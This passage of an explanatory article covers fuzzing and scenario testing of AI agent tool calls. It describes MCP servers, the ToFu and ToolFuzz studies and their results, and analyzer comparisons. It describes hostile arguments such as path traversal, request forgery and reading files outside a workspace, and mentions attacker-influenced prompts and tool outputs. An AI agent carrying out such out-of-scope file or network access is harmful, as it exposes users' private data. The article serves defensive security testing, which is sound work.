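# Function-call fuzzing and multi-agent scenario testing of AI agent systems

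## What agents, tool calls and fuzzing are

An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text) working in a loop. The model chooses an action, calls a tool to carry it out, reads the result, and repeats this until the task ends. A tool is another piece of software, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. Agents also increasingly pass work to one another, often in messages of ordinary prose. Function-call fuzzing and multi-agent scenario testing are ways to find out how such systems fail. In function-call fuzzing, a tester sends large numbers of odd, malformed or hostile inputs across the boundary between model and tool. In multi-agent scenario testing, a tester simulates a situation with several agents, disturbs something, and records how they interact. Both come from methods that software engineers developed for programs without language models, chiefly fuzzing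 and fault injection.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks a purchasing assistant what fifty pumps would cost. The model cannot look up a price, because all it can do is write text. So the software between the model and the tools, the orchestrator, hands the model a description of each available tool together with the employee's question. The description holds a name, a sentence on what the tool does, and a tool schema, which lists the arguments, their types, and which of them the caller must supply. An invented price tool could have this description, in the common text format JSON:

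```json
{
  "name": "get_quote",
  "description": "Supplier's unit price for a part",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "part": { "type": "string" },
      "quantity": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["part"]
  }
}
```

If the model settles on this tool, it writes a tool call to match. Without its version and identification fields, the call looks like this:

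```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_quote",
    "arguments": { "part": "PX-210", "quantity": 50 }
  }
}
```

The orchestrator parses this text, finds the tool by its name and runs it with those arguments. The tool replies with, for example, an amount of 9,000 and the currency code USD. The orchestrator adds the reply to the text in front of the model, which then either answers the employee or makes another call. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, write the whole path as

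input → M → C → H → T → output

where M is the model, C the tool call, H the orchestrator and T the tool. The call C is just a tool's name with a value for each argument, ⟨T, {a₁ = v₁, …, aₙ = vₙ}⟩. The output can return to the same model, which closes the loop, or go on to a different one, which makes the system a multi-agent one.

The model picks the tools and fills in their arguments during the task. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChainFuzzer* that the sequence of calls can therefore differ between two runs of nearly the same request. For this reason, testers keep a trace, the ordered record of a run's model outputs, calls, replies and messages. They also have to check more than the model's final answer, because many tools have side effects, such as overwriting a file or changing a database record. In a silent failure, a run reports success even though its result or side effect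 is wrong.

A schema constrains little beyond the form of an argument. The word "fifty" in the quantity field would violate the schema above, but −5 would pass because it is an integer. Ananto and colleagues show that an argument can satisfy its schema and still be hostile.

### MCP servers

Orchestrators need an agreed way to discover and call tools. A common standard for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the protocol. On the agent's side, a host application runs one or more clients (Model Context Protocol, 2026, *Architecture*). A client requests a server's list of tools, passes it to the model, forwards the model's calls and returns the replies. The host and clients together do the orchestrator's work. MCP's maintainers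 report close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This figure doesn't measure the number of users, but it explains why so much of the testing literature is about MCP.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol has no sessions, so a server that needs to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model must copy into its later calls. The model can lose or garble this identifier. The protocol's *Tools* (2026) page distinguishes two kinds of failure. A protocol error means that the request itself was unusable, for instance because it named a tool that does not exist. A tool execution error arrives inside an ordinary reply, with a flag and an explanation such as "the date must be in the future", so that the model can correct its arguments and try again. Clients should pass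 execution errors on to the model. They may also pass on protocol errors, but models recover from these less often.

The same page requires servers to validate all inputs. It recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model and give a person the chance to refuse a call. A tester has to run a given server or client to find out whether it does these things.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find those that make it fail. The idea came from a stormy night when one of its inventors logged on to his computer from home over a telephone line. The rain added stray characters to what he typed, and he was surprised that they crashed standard programs. This led to a class assignment in autumn 1988, which a University of Wisconsin page preserves. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989)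 report testing 88 utility programs across seven versions of the UNIX operating system. On most versions, between a quarter and a third of the utilities they tried crashed or hung.

Their set-up already had the three parts of every fuzzer. The input generator was a program called `fuzz`, which produced up to 100,000 random characters at a time and could repeat a sequence when given the same starting number. The harness, the code that feeds inputs to the program and records what happens, was a set of scripts that ran each utility and saved any input that caused a crash. It also included a small program that imitated a terminal for utilities that expect a keyboard. The oracle, the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure, was crude. A utility failed if it crashed or looped forever, and nobody checked whether the other runs produced correct output.

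*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, a later survey by Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), defines fuzzing by its inputs, which come from a space that "protrudes" beyond the one the program's developer expected. A generator can build such inputs from scratch or mutate a valid example. Given the call above, a mutating generator might change 50 to −5, replace the part number with an empty string, or drop the part number. The survey defines the oracle as a program that determines whether a run violates a specific security policy. The simplest such policy is that the program must not crash, but it suits agents poorly, because an assistant can order 500 pumps instead of 50 without crashing anything. In *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), the oracle therefore inspects the state that the agent leaves behind, for example whether a flight reservation is confirmed under the right passenger's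 name.

Fuzzers also differ in how much they observe of the program under test. A black-box fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs. This takes little computation, but *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) notes the usual complaint that blind mutation has trouble reaching much of the code. If a branch runs only when a 32-bit field holds one exact value, a random guess hits it about once in 4.3 billion tries. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals. It typically collects the conditions that each branch places on the input and solves them for an input that takes a different branch, which is systematic but slow. A grey-box fuzzer uses partial information, most often coverage, a measure of how much of the system the tests have exercised. It records which code each input reached, keeps the inputs that reached new code, and mutates those further.

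An agent's tester may well have the source code of the tools but be able only to send text to the model and read its replies. Code coverage then measures how much of the tools' code the tests ran, but shows little about the model's choices. To measure how much of the agent's behaviour the tests exercised, the tester also has to track something else, such as which tools the agent called and in what order.

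### Fault injection and chaos engineering

A fuzzer varies a program's inputs. In fault injection, the tester deliberately introduces an error at a chosen point, often well inside a system, and observes how the rest responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that testers do this because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. Early fault injectors imitated hardware errors in processors and memory. Later ones drop, delay, duplicate or corrupt the traffic between programs in networks and distributed software.

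Chaos engineering is fault injection in production, on the live system with real users. It comes from Netflix, which publicly documented its "Simian Army" of fault-injecting programs in 2011 (*Chaos Engineering in the Wild*, 2025). The best known, Chaos Monkey, shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines, but only during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. In *Chaos Engineering*, Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) describe the purpose as building confidence that a distributed system can withstand turbulent conditions. They cite a study in which mishandled non-fatal errors accounted for 92% of catastrophic failures, so the code that handles small faults deserves more testing than it tends to get.

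A chaos engineering test is a controlled experiment. Engineers first pick a measure of normal service, which at Netflix was the number of viewers who start a video each second. They divide a small share of users into two groups and inject a fault for only one group. In Basiri and colleagues' example, the fault disables the service that records where each viewer stopped watching. The engineers try to disprove the hypothesis that both groups will keep starting videos at about the same rate. They either find a weakness or gain somewhat more reason to trust the system.

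### Cascading failure

In a cascading failure, one component's error causes errors in others, and the final error is larger than the first. Suppose the pump quote from earlier now passes through three agents. The supplier is Japanese, and its price tool returns 9,000 US dollars per pump. The pricing agent mistakes the figure for yen and, at 150 yen to the dollar, records a unit price of $60. The purchasing agent, which may spend up to $5,000 without approval, calculates that fifty pumps cost $3,000 and orders them. The company now owes $450,000. A reporting agent then compares the order with the recorded price, finds $60 in both, and certifies the order as correct.

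The first mistake was a single misread word. The purchasing agent then committed to an order based on it, and the reporting agent missed the error because it checked the order against a record containing the same mistake. If the purchasing agent had questioned the pump's low price, the mistake would have stopped at one wrong record instead of cascading.

Cascades also happen in conventional distributed systems. Basiri and colleagues describe a service that returns a momentary error, which a cache wrongly stores and then returns to other clients that make the same request. Those clients at least receive a recognisable error, whereas in the pump example every message is well formed and every figure is plausible. According to Zhou and colleagues, the distinctive problem with agents that communicate in natural language is that a message can lose or change its content and still be readable to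 the agent that receives it.

### Where a test can intervene

The purchasing system offers six places to intervene.

| Place | What the tester does | In the pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments going to a tool | Calls the tool directly, with no model involved | Asks for a quote on −5 pumps |
| The user's request | Rewords or complicates the request and runs the agent on it | Changes the part number halfway through the sentence |
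| The sequence of calls | Drives the agent through a chain in which one tool's output feeds another | Has one tool save the quote to a file that a second tool opens |
| The tool's reply | Withholds, delays or alters what comes back | Deletes the currency code |
| Messages between agents | Drops, truncates or corrupts a message in transit | Cuts the pricing agent's message short before the currency |
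| The whole scenario | Sets up roles, goals, tools and disturbances, then lets the agents act | Gives two purchasing agents one shared budget and doubles the price midway |

Tests lower in the table cover more of the system and are harder to interpret. A direct call to a tool is fast and usually repeatable, but it doesn't show whether any agent would ever make that call. A scenario can show this. However, the agents may take a different route on every run, so the tester needs many runs and has to work out from the traces which step caused the damage.

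### Accidents and attacks

A disturbance is an attack if somebody chose it for its effect, and an accidental fault if nobody chose it. The trace might look identical in both cases. For example, the currency code may be missing because the network cut the reply short or because a dishonest supplier left it off.

Testers should pick inputs differently for accidents and attacks, and a failure rate means something different in each case. For accidents, they should sample from what happens in the world, and Basiri and colleagues suggest starting with the causes of past outages. If an accident spoils one order in 10,000, a company can weigh that loss against the cost of preventing it. But an attacker who learns which input spoils the order can send it every time, so the one-in-10,000 rate no longer predicts how often orders will fail, and the tester has to search for the worst input an attacker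 could deliver. Security red teams, who test a system by acting as its adversary, work on this second problem, as do Ananto and colleagues, who treat every argument as potentially hostile because an attacker may have influenced the user's prompt, a web page the agent retrieved or the output of another tool. Zhou and colleagues study communication faults and do not cover deliberate attacks.

The same bug can cause accidental failures and let attackers in, though. Miller and colleagues set out to study line noise, but one of the bugs they found came from the same programming practice that the Internet worm of 1988 had exploited as one of its ways into computers.

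## Sending malformed and hostile arguments straight to a tool

A tester can leave the model out and call a tool directly. This takes only a small client that requests the list of tools from a server and then sends calls with arguments the tester chooses. ToFu, the fuzzer that Ananto and colleagues built, makes a median of about 43 calls a second. The tester can replay any call that went wrong.

A call can fit its schema and still be hostile, so testers assume that a tool may receive any argument the schema allows and must check the values itself.

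### Invalid, extreme and out-of-bounds arguments

Take an invented tool that reads files for an office assistant:

```json
{
  "name": "read_note",
  "description": "Returns the text of a file in the user's workspace",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": { "type": "string" },
      "max_lines": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

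Suppose the workspace is the folder `/work`. A tester might send these four sets of arguments:

| Arguments | Does the schema allow them? | What a sound tool does |
|---|---|---|
| `{"max_lines": 20}` | No, the path is missing | Returns an error that names the missing field |
| `{"path": 7}` | No, the path is a number | Returns an error that names the wrong type |
| `{"path": "plan.txt", "max_lines": 0}` | Yes | Returns no lines, or an error, without hanging |
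| `{"path": "/payroll/march.txt"}` | Yes | Refuses, because the file lies outside `/work` |

The first two calls mostly test the validator in front of the tool. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, notes that a server can use the schema to reject invalid arguments before the tool's logic runs. If it does, the file reader never receives the number 7. Such calls are still worth sending because, as *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) points out, a server can compile and start normally yet break the protocol once requests arrive.

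A tester can also corrupt the message that carries the call. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 live servers on the public internet with a program called Corvus. One of its modules sends messages with a wrong version number, a missing identifier or an unknown method name. It records a finding if the server replies with internal file paths or a stack trace (a list of the functions that were running when the program failed) instead of a standard error. Corvus recorded such findings on 52 servers, at medium severity or below.

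Zero lines, an empty path and a line count in the billions are boundary values, meaning inputs at the edge of what makes sense. The tool's description doesn't specify whether a request for zero lines should return an empty reply or an error, so the tester can only look for clear malfunctions, such as a hang or an uncaught exception.

The payroll call is harder to judge. Only the words "in the user's workspace" rule it out. If the tool opens the payroll file and returns its text, nothing crashes and the reply is well formed, so a crash oracle counts the run as a pass. The oracle can even rank two tools wrongly, failing one that crashes on the outside path and passing one that returns the payroll text. Ananto and colleagues use the term *semantic security bug* for a run like this, which fits the tool's interface but violates a security property implied by its documentation.

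### Choosing the arguments

Purely random text is a poor way to test `read_note`, because most of it fails validation or names a file that doesn't exist. Fuzzers for MCP servers therefore start from the schema. The open-source *MCP Server Fuzzer* uses the schema to generate requests, and evaluates the server by its responses and by checks against the protocol specification. It doesn't measure coverage. An earlier version, *MCP Fuzzer*, first sends valid, realistic data, such as correctly formatted timestamps and identifiers. If the tool fails on these, the tester learns that it is broken or misconfigured before spending time on odd inputs.

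A fuzzer can also keep a fixed list of awkward values for each type. When ToFu has no model available, it tries seven boundary values for a number, five prepared strings for a string, both values for a true-or-false argument, and a few values of the wrong type. This takes almost no computation, but a file path and a person's name are tested with the same strings.

A language model can read a tool's description and write arguments that suit the tool. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents cope with changes to MCP servers, has a model write test cases from a tool's schema, some complete and some with required fields missing. The model labels each case with the expected result, either success or a validation error. These labels give the tester an oracle in advance, but they have no category for a valid call that the tool should refuse.

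### How ToFu turns a description into a test

ToFu takes this missing category from the tool's description. The server's developer has already written there that `path` means a file in the workspace, because the model needs that information, and a fuzzer can use the same text as a specification.

ToFu first parses the metadata, which means that it collects each tool's name, description and argument schema and converts them to one format. It then matches each argument with *sanitizers*. The word usually refers to a check for low-level memory errors. In ToFu a sanitizer is a reusable security test with four parts,

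S = ⟨A, G, O, I⟩

where A states which arguments the test applies to, G describes the hostile inputs to generate, O is the property that must hold, and I lists what the fuzzer must observe to decide. For a path, A covers arguments that name files or folders, and G produces paths that lead out of the permitted folder. O requires every file the tool opens to lie inside that folder, and I asks for a record of opened files. ToFu has 74 sanitizers, most of them tied to an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of recurring software flaws.

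A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the tool's description and selects the sanitizers that apply, on average three per tool. For sanitizers that check the tool's reply, the model also writes a rule for how the tool should handle a hostile input. The rule can require the tool to reject the input, allow it to return one of a few harmless fallback values such as an empty list, or let it accept anything. Ordinary code evaluates the runs without the model, but if the model wrongly chooses "accept anything", a check is switched off for that tool.

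Next, the model writes about eleven starting inputs, or seeds, by fitting prepared hostile values into the tool's schema. The harness mutates individual arguments and assembles a complete call around them, because mutating the raw text of the call would mostly produce broken requests that never reached the tool. From here on, ToFu runs without the model, as a grey-box fuzzer guided by code coverage.

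ToFu has two ways of deciding whether a call did harm. If the tool is a Python program running inside the fuzzer's own process, ToFu attaches *tracers* to the functions that open files, start other programs or make network connections. These functions are sinks, operations where bad input does damage. Let τ(T, x, I) be the events that the tracers record when tool T runs on input x. The oracle is then

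O(τ(T, x, I)) = 1 if the events violate the property, and 0 otherwise.

For `read_note`, the check resolves any shortcuts and links in the path the tool actually opened, then tests whether the result lies under `/work`. Disguising the path doesn't affect the result, because the check depends on which file was opened, not on how the path was spelled.

ToFu has no tracers for tools written in JavaScript, which run in a separate process. There it falls back on the outcome and reports a violation when

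V(x) ∧ ¬Reject(T(x), E).

V(x) means a sanitizer flagged the input as invalid or malicious. Reject means the tool did not accept the input, judging by its reply T(x) and any side effects E the fuzzer could observe. In short, ToFu flagged the input but the tool accepted it.

Ananto and colleagues describe one such case in a JavaScript tool that takes "the URL of the webpage to screenshot" and returns a picture of the page. The server checks only that the argument is a well-formed URL. ToFu passed it the address of a file on the server's own disk, and the tool returned a picture of the file and a success message. Only the word "webpage" ruled out that address. They confirmed the bug by replaying the call by hand.

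The outcome rule gives weaker evidence than a tracer. It could flag a tool that accepts a hostile path, silently reduces it to a safe one and reports success. In the study described next, ToFu observed the dangerous operation itself, or a hostile value copied unchanged into the output, for 326 of its 508 candidate bugs. For the other 182, the evidence was that the tool had accepted something it should have refused.

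### A study of 273 servers

Ananto and colleagues started from a public catalogue of 13,875 MCP server records. They kept only Python and JavaScript projects with at least ten GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity, and found tools in 1,404 of them. They were able to install 482 of these and get a list of tools from each, but only 273 had at least one tool that completed a call successfully. Those 273 servers list 3,405 tools, of which a typical full run executed about 1,500. The study therefore covers fairly popular open-source servers that need little setup, and fewer than half of their tools.

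ToFu spent 60 seconds on each tool and produced 508 candidate bugs over several campaigns. Ananto and colleagues reproduced each candidate and read the code, then rejected 103 as not vulnerable and merged 152 duplicates. The remaining 253 bugs affect 343 tools in 118 servers.

| Bug class | Bugs | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Returns part of its input unescaped, so that a browser, for example, might run it as code |
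| Path traversal | 64 | Reads or writes files outside the permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Lets the caller forge lines in a log |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Connects to an address, often an internal one, that the caller shouldn't reach |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | Reads a sensitive file and sends its contents out |
| Command injection | 3 | Runs part of an argument as a system command |
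| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Leaves a temporary file behind after the call |

Reflected output and log injection make up 173 of the 253 bugs, or 68%. Their harm depends on what happens afterwards. Unescaped markup does nothing until a program interprets it, and Ananto and colleagues rate log injection as low impact when the log only holds debugging messages. The 79 path traversal, request forgery, exfiltration and command injection bugs are generally more serious, because the tool itself accesses something it should not.

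Published vulnerabilities look quite different from fuzzer findings. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) filtered 119 entries from the public CVE register of software vulnerabilities down to 24 that concern MCP. Most involve command injection, path traversal or remote code execution, and most are rated high or critical. People probably report serious flaws more readily, whereas a fuzzer reports whatever its oracles can detect, so neither mix is a good estimate of what an average server contains.

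ToFu found 231 of the 253 bugs within a minute per tool, and the other 22 between 111 seconds and 70 minutes into longer runs. Only 34 servers received a 24-hour run, so the remaining servers may also have bugs that take longer to find.

### Which parts of ToFu matter

Ananto and colleagues also removed ToFu's components one at a time and reran it on the same servers. They didn't review these results by hand, so the figures are counts of candidates. The complete fuzzer produced an average of 430 candidates per run.

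| Version of ToFu | Candidates | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (mean of three runs) | 430 | |
| Standard seeds in place of model-written ones | 396 | −8% |
| No selection of sanitizers by the model | 311 | −28% |
| Neither model stage | 293 | −32% |
| No seeds at all | 244 | −43% |

The model's selection changes the kinds of bug found, as well as adding the third shown in the fourth row. Without it, path traversal fell from about 100 candidates to none and request forgery from about 40 to four, while reflected output rose slightly. Only the eleven sanitizers that run on every call remained, and they mostly catch the milder classes. Seeds matter because a fuzzer that starts from nothing has to find a path out of the workspace by chance. Without seeds, ToFu reported one path traversal instead of the usual 100 or so.

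Running all 74 sanitizers on every tool, rather than a selection, was no slower but more than doubled the number of reports. Over 90% of the reports on tools that only this version flagged were false. This version also found 13 real bugs that the normal version had missed. Five of them were in a single JavaScript server, for which the model had chosen a tracer that works only in Python.

Tracers made a large difference where they could run. Removing them cut the number of candidates in Python servers from 169 to 107 in the run that Ananto and colleagues examined, but barely changed the number in JavaScript servers.

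The three runs of the complete fuzzer agreed on the total number of bugs to within about 2%, but they found somewhat different bugs. Ananto and colleagues compared the runs in pairs and divided the number of bugs found by both runs by the number found by either, which gave 0.75 to 0.81. Only 342 candidates appeared in all three runs, although the model's output was identical each time and only the fuzzer's random choices differed. A bug may therefore disappear from the next report without having been fixed, and replaying the saved input is a better check.

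### Why analyzers disagree

Many security tools for MCP servers are static analyzers, which look for dangerous patterns in the source code or tool descriptions without sending any hostile calls. They can examine a server that won't start, and they don't need passwords. Ananto and colleagues compared ToFu with five other analyzers on the 273 servers. One of the five, *VIPER-MCP* (2026), first traces untrusted data through the code, then has an agent try to trigger what it found.

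| Analyzer | How it works | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToFu | Sends hostile arguments directly | 118 | |
| ToolFuzz | Has an agent carry out model-written requests | 92 | 56 |
| *VIPER-MCP*, code stage | Traces untrusted data to dangerous operations | 48 | 36 |
| *VIPER-MCP*, agent stage | Tries to trigger the code stage's findings | 11 | 7 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Applies rules and a model to descriptions and code | 46 | 23 |
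| CodeQL | Runs general security queries on source code | 95 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Gives a model's verdict on each tool | 119 | 71 |

Between them, the five other analyzers flagged 198 servers. ToFu flagged 110 of these, plus eight that none of the others flagged. Nobody knows the true number of vulnerable servers, and Ananto and colleagues reviewed ToFu's findings far more thoroughly than the others', so the table can't be used to rank the analyzers.

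Much of the disagreement comes from what each analyzer counts as a finding. On a server for Google's office software, CodeQL raised 59 alerts and ToFu raised none. Most of CodeQL's alerts there and on similar servers concerned matters unrelated to tool arguments, such as the logging of sensitive variables. ToFu had hardly tested the Google server, because only one of the server's tools worked without a Google account. Both results are accurate, but neither shows whether the server is safe to call.

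On another server, the code stage of *VIPER-MCP* found a route by which a caller's URL reached a network request. Such a route shows only that a hostile URL could reach the request, so confirming the bug requires sending one. VIPER-MCP's agent tried the tool with an ordinary public address instead, and the finding stayed unconfirmed. ToFu sent hostile addresses to the same server and reported the bug.

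Static alerts are also often wrong. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, assembled 64,611 distinct MCP servers and got more than 37,000 running. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, which is too many to help anyone decide which to install. When they checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were true, and different scanners gave inconsistent results.

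### Other kinds of runtime evidence

Several of the same researchers built a runtime tester in response. *FlowGuard* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of placeholder text that looks like a password, which a scanner can easily report as a leak. The tester sends valid calls and looks for evidence that the dangerous operation happened. On 1,880 test cases, it reached an F1 score of 0.879 for command injection and 0.942 for file access. F1 combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of real problems found, and 1 is perfect. The tester also reported 523 findings in 326 real servers.

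Runtime evidence can also mislead if it isn't relevant to the question being tested. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) run a server in an isolated container, send it hostile inputs and record from the operating system's kernel which files it opens, which programs it starts and which connections it makes. Of nine deliberately vulnerable servers, their static analyzer detected two and the runtime test detected all nine.

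The static analyzer missed the other seven because it couldn't read JavaScript, so this result is weaker evidence for running the code than it appears. More importantly, five of those seven servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws were as different as a misleading name and outdated components. The monitor was probably detecting activity the servers had in common. It detects what a server can do, such as writing files, which a sound file editor also does. The trial included no harmless servers, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

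A tester who has no access to the machine has to infer flaws from the server's replies. In one case of request forgery, Padilla had Corvus pass a server the address of an internal cloud service. The reply took 11.9 seconds, against 0.3 seconds for a comparison call, which suggested that the server had tried to connect. Since a slow network could also cause such a delay, Padilla reviewed all high-confidence findings by hand and ended with 68 reportable vulnerabilities. He left out tests that might overload a server, because the servers belonged to other people.

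*MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes another oracle. Its system plants recognisable markers in files, environment settings and tool inputs before running a tool, then looks for them in what the tool returns to the model. If a marker from a private file appears there, the tool has leaked that file. This method doesn't require knowing what the tool is supposed to do, but it can't detect harm caused by what the tool writes or deletes.

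The open-source *mcplint 0.4.0* offers coverage-guided fuzzing for crashes and edge cases, and separate rules for security flaws. Even with coverage guidance, a check that detects only crashes will miss a tool that wrongly returns payroll data without crashing.

### Where direct calls fall short

ToFu's main obstacle was getting tools to work. Among the servers that another analyzer flagged but ToFu didn't, about 63% failed to start in the test set-up, hung, or rejected every input at a credential or format check. On a server for the website software Sitecore, ToFu called all 123 tools, and 122 never returned a success because they couldn't log in. The tester has to supply test accounts and a working copy of whatever system the tool connects to, because more fuzzing time won't fix these failures.

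ToFu also tests one call at a time, so it can miss a bug that appears only after an earlier call has created a file or opened a session. Some flaws also produce no event that an oracle can observe. Roughly a fifth of the servers that only static analyzers flagged had problems such as overly permissive rules about which websites may connect, or two operations that conflict only if they run at the same time. Ananto and colleagues consider static analysis the better method for such flaws.

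Checking a tool against its description is less reliable when the description is inaccurate or vague. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examined 2,214 servers and found widespread mismatches between tools' descriptions and their code, including side effects that the descriptions leave out. ToFu treats such a mismatch as a bug in the code, but sometimes the description is out of date, so a reviewer has to find out what the developer intended. ToFu can also miss bugs when a description is vague. If `read_note` had the description "reads a file", ToFu would probably not flag the payroll call.

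Tools that exist to run code are the hardest to judge. One server in the comparison runs scripts in AppleScript, Apple's automation language. The agent stage of *VIPER-MCP* had the tool read a system file and counted this as a successful exploit. ToFu called the same tool more than 2,000 times and raised no alert, because none of the sanitizers selected for it treats a script as hostile when the argument is supposed to be a script. ToFu's result seems right as a judgment about bugs, since the tool did what its description offers, but it doesn't justify giving the tool to an agent that reads strangers' email. The safety of such a tool depends on who may call it and what the scripts can reach, and varying the arguments doesn't test either.

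## Finding user requests that make the agent call a tool wrongly

A tool can pass every test of its arguments and still give the user a wrong result, because the model chooses which arguments to send. To test this choice, the tester generates a request in ordinary language, gives it to an agent, and examines the call that the model writes. For the purchasing assistant, the tester might ask the price of "a gross of PX-210s" and check that the quantity in the call is 144. Some testers look for innocent requests that produce wrong calls, while others look for requests that would let an attacker reach a dangerous operation through the agent.

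### Descriptions that mislead the model

The model's only information about a tool is its name, description and schema, so a fault in these can cause a wrong call even if the tool's code is sound. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) calls a description underspecified if it omits something the caller needs, overspecified if it makes the tool look narrower than it is, and ill-specified if it doesn't match what the tool does. The description of `get_quote` is underspecified because it doesn't give the currency. It would be overspecified if it mentioned only pumps when the tool prices every part, and ill-specified if it gave the currency as dollars when the tool returns yen.

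One of Milev and colleagues' cases is a tool that searches PubMed, a database of medical papers. When asked for cancer papers from 2020 that used RNA technology, the agent searched for "cancer RNA technology 2020" and got a paper from 2024. The tool's description had left out PubMed's special syntax for dates. Once they added it, the agent wrote a proper date range and got a paper from November 2020. The tool had run the original search as given, so a fuzzer that calls tools directly would probably have reported nothing.

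### From a breaking argument to a request

Milev and colleagues' ToolFuzz uses one method to find requests that make a tool raise an error and another to find requests that lead to a wrong answer. Their running example for both is a map-search tool with a single text argument. According to its description, the tool can locate places by name and handle simple queries such as "libraries in San Francisco". The code rejects any query of 100 characters or more, but this limit isn't in the description.

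To find errors, ToolFuzz first analyses the tool's code for the argument format it expects, such as a fixed prefix, and uses a library of realistic fake data to generate arguments that fit. It calls the tool directly with these arguments and keeps the ones that cause an error. For the map tool, one of these is a long string of postal addresses. ToolFuzz then instructs the agent's model to call the tool with exactly that argument. If the model refuses, ToolFuzz drops the argument, on the assumption that it falls outside the tool's documented purpose. Otherwise, a language model writes a request that a user might type, in this case to locate places at those addresses. Finally, ToolFuzz gives the request to the agent and keeps it only if the tool fails again.

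Milev and colleagues consider this method free of false positives because ToolFuzz observes the error itself. However, an observed error isn't always a bug in the tool. In this example, the fault is the sentence missing from the tool's description. Rejecting an overlong query with a clear message is reasonable, and a capable agent could split the list and try again.

### From one request to several wordings

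A wrong answer is harder to detect, since nobody has prepared the right answers to thousands of generated requests. ToolFuzz relies on the principle that requests with the same meaning should get the same result. A language model writes a template such as "Find [A] near [B]" and fills the gaps with synonyms. The map tool failed on this set:

| Request | Query the agent sent | Results |
|---|---|---|
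| Find grocery store near San Jose | grocery store near San Jose | 0 |
| Find supermarket near SJ USA | supermarket near San Jose, USA | 10 |
| Find food market near San Jose California | food market near San Jose California | 0 |
| Find grocery market near SJ CA | grocery market near San Jose, CA | 0 |

The tool's example code explains the difference. It sends queries that mention a supermarket, coffee shop, library or office to a search for buildings, and all other queries to a search for natural features. The model could not have inferred this rule from the description.

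ToolFuzz checks whether the arguments are identical across the set, then whether the outputs are. Both comparisons are exact, so "San Jose" and "San Jose, CA" count as different, and these checks alone would raise many false alarms. ToolFuzz therefore also has a model answer the requests without the tool and takes the majority answer as the expected one. A model then rates, from 1 to 10, how similar the agent's answer is to the expected one, with 5 as the threshold. In the example, the expected answer listed several grocery chains, but the agent replied that it had found no shops.

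ToolFuzz reports a set only if all three checks fail. This reduces false alarms, but ToolFuzz misses a tool that gives the same wrong answer to every wording, because it passes the output check.

### What ToolFuzz found

Milev and colleagues tested 32 public tools from LangChain, a software kit for building agents, and 35 tools they wrote themselves. No earlier tester existed, so they compared theirs with two simple alternatives in which GPT-4o writes requests intended to make the tool fail. One gives GPT-4o the tool's name and description, and the other adds its source code.

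| Method | Requests tried for errors | Distinct errors | Requests tried for wrong answers | Confirmed wrong | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with description | 28,824 | 38 | 7,308 | 11 | 113 |
| GPT-4o with description and code | 20,440 | 42 | 9,701 | 15 | 163 |
| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 41 | 2,521 | 622 | 534 |

All three methods found about the same number of distinct errors, but ToolFuzz needed only a sixth to a ninth as many requests.

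Milev and colleagues claim that ToolFuzz finds about 20 times as many requests that lead to wrong answers as the alternatives do. In their table the difference is larger. ToolFuzz found 622 such requests, which is 57 times as many as one alternative, 41 times as many as the other, and 24 times as many as the 26 found by both together. The claim doesn't hold for runtime errors, where ToolFuzz produced 999 failing requests and the alternatives produced 11,326 and 6,939, many of them repeats of the same error. The 622 are also requests rather than separate flaws. ToolFuzz writes sets of requests that mean the same thing, so one sentence missing from a tool's description can account for several of them.

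Milev and colleagues read all 1,156 of ToolFuzz's reports of wrong answers and found that 46% were false. For the simple alternatives, the share was more than 90%.

The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are several generations old, so the counts are a poor guide to how often current agents fail. The method is still in use, and Ananto and colleagues included it in their 2026 comparison on MCP servers.

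### Repairing the description

The failing requests can also help repair a tool's description. Milev and colleagues gave a model the original description and requests that had failed, and asked it to write a better description. They then measured how many tasks an agent completed with each version.

| Tools | Original description | Rewritten without failing requests | Rewritten with failing requests |
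|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 21.5% | 25.4% | 30.4% |
| File management | 22.2% | 30.1% | 33.4% |
| GitHub | 62.6% | 64.5% | 68.8% |

The total gain was 6 to 11 percentage points, but part of it came simply from having a model rewrite the description. For the file tools, a rewrite based on only the description and source code reached 31.9%, and adding the failing requests raised this by only 1.5 points. The benchmarks contain 193 file tasks and 54 GitHub tasks, so some of these differences amount to two or three tasks. The results are decent evidence that better descriptions help, but weaker evidence that a fuzzer is needed to write them.

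### Requests that the agent misreads

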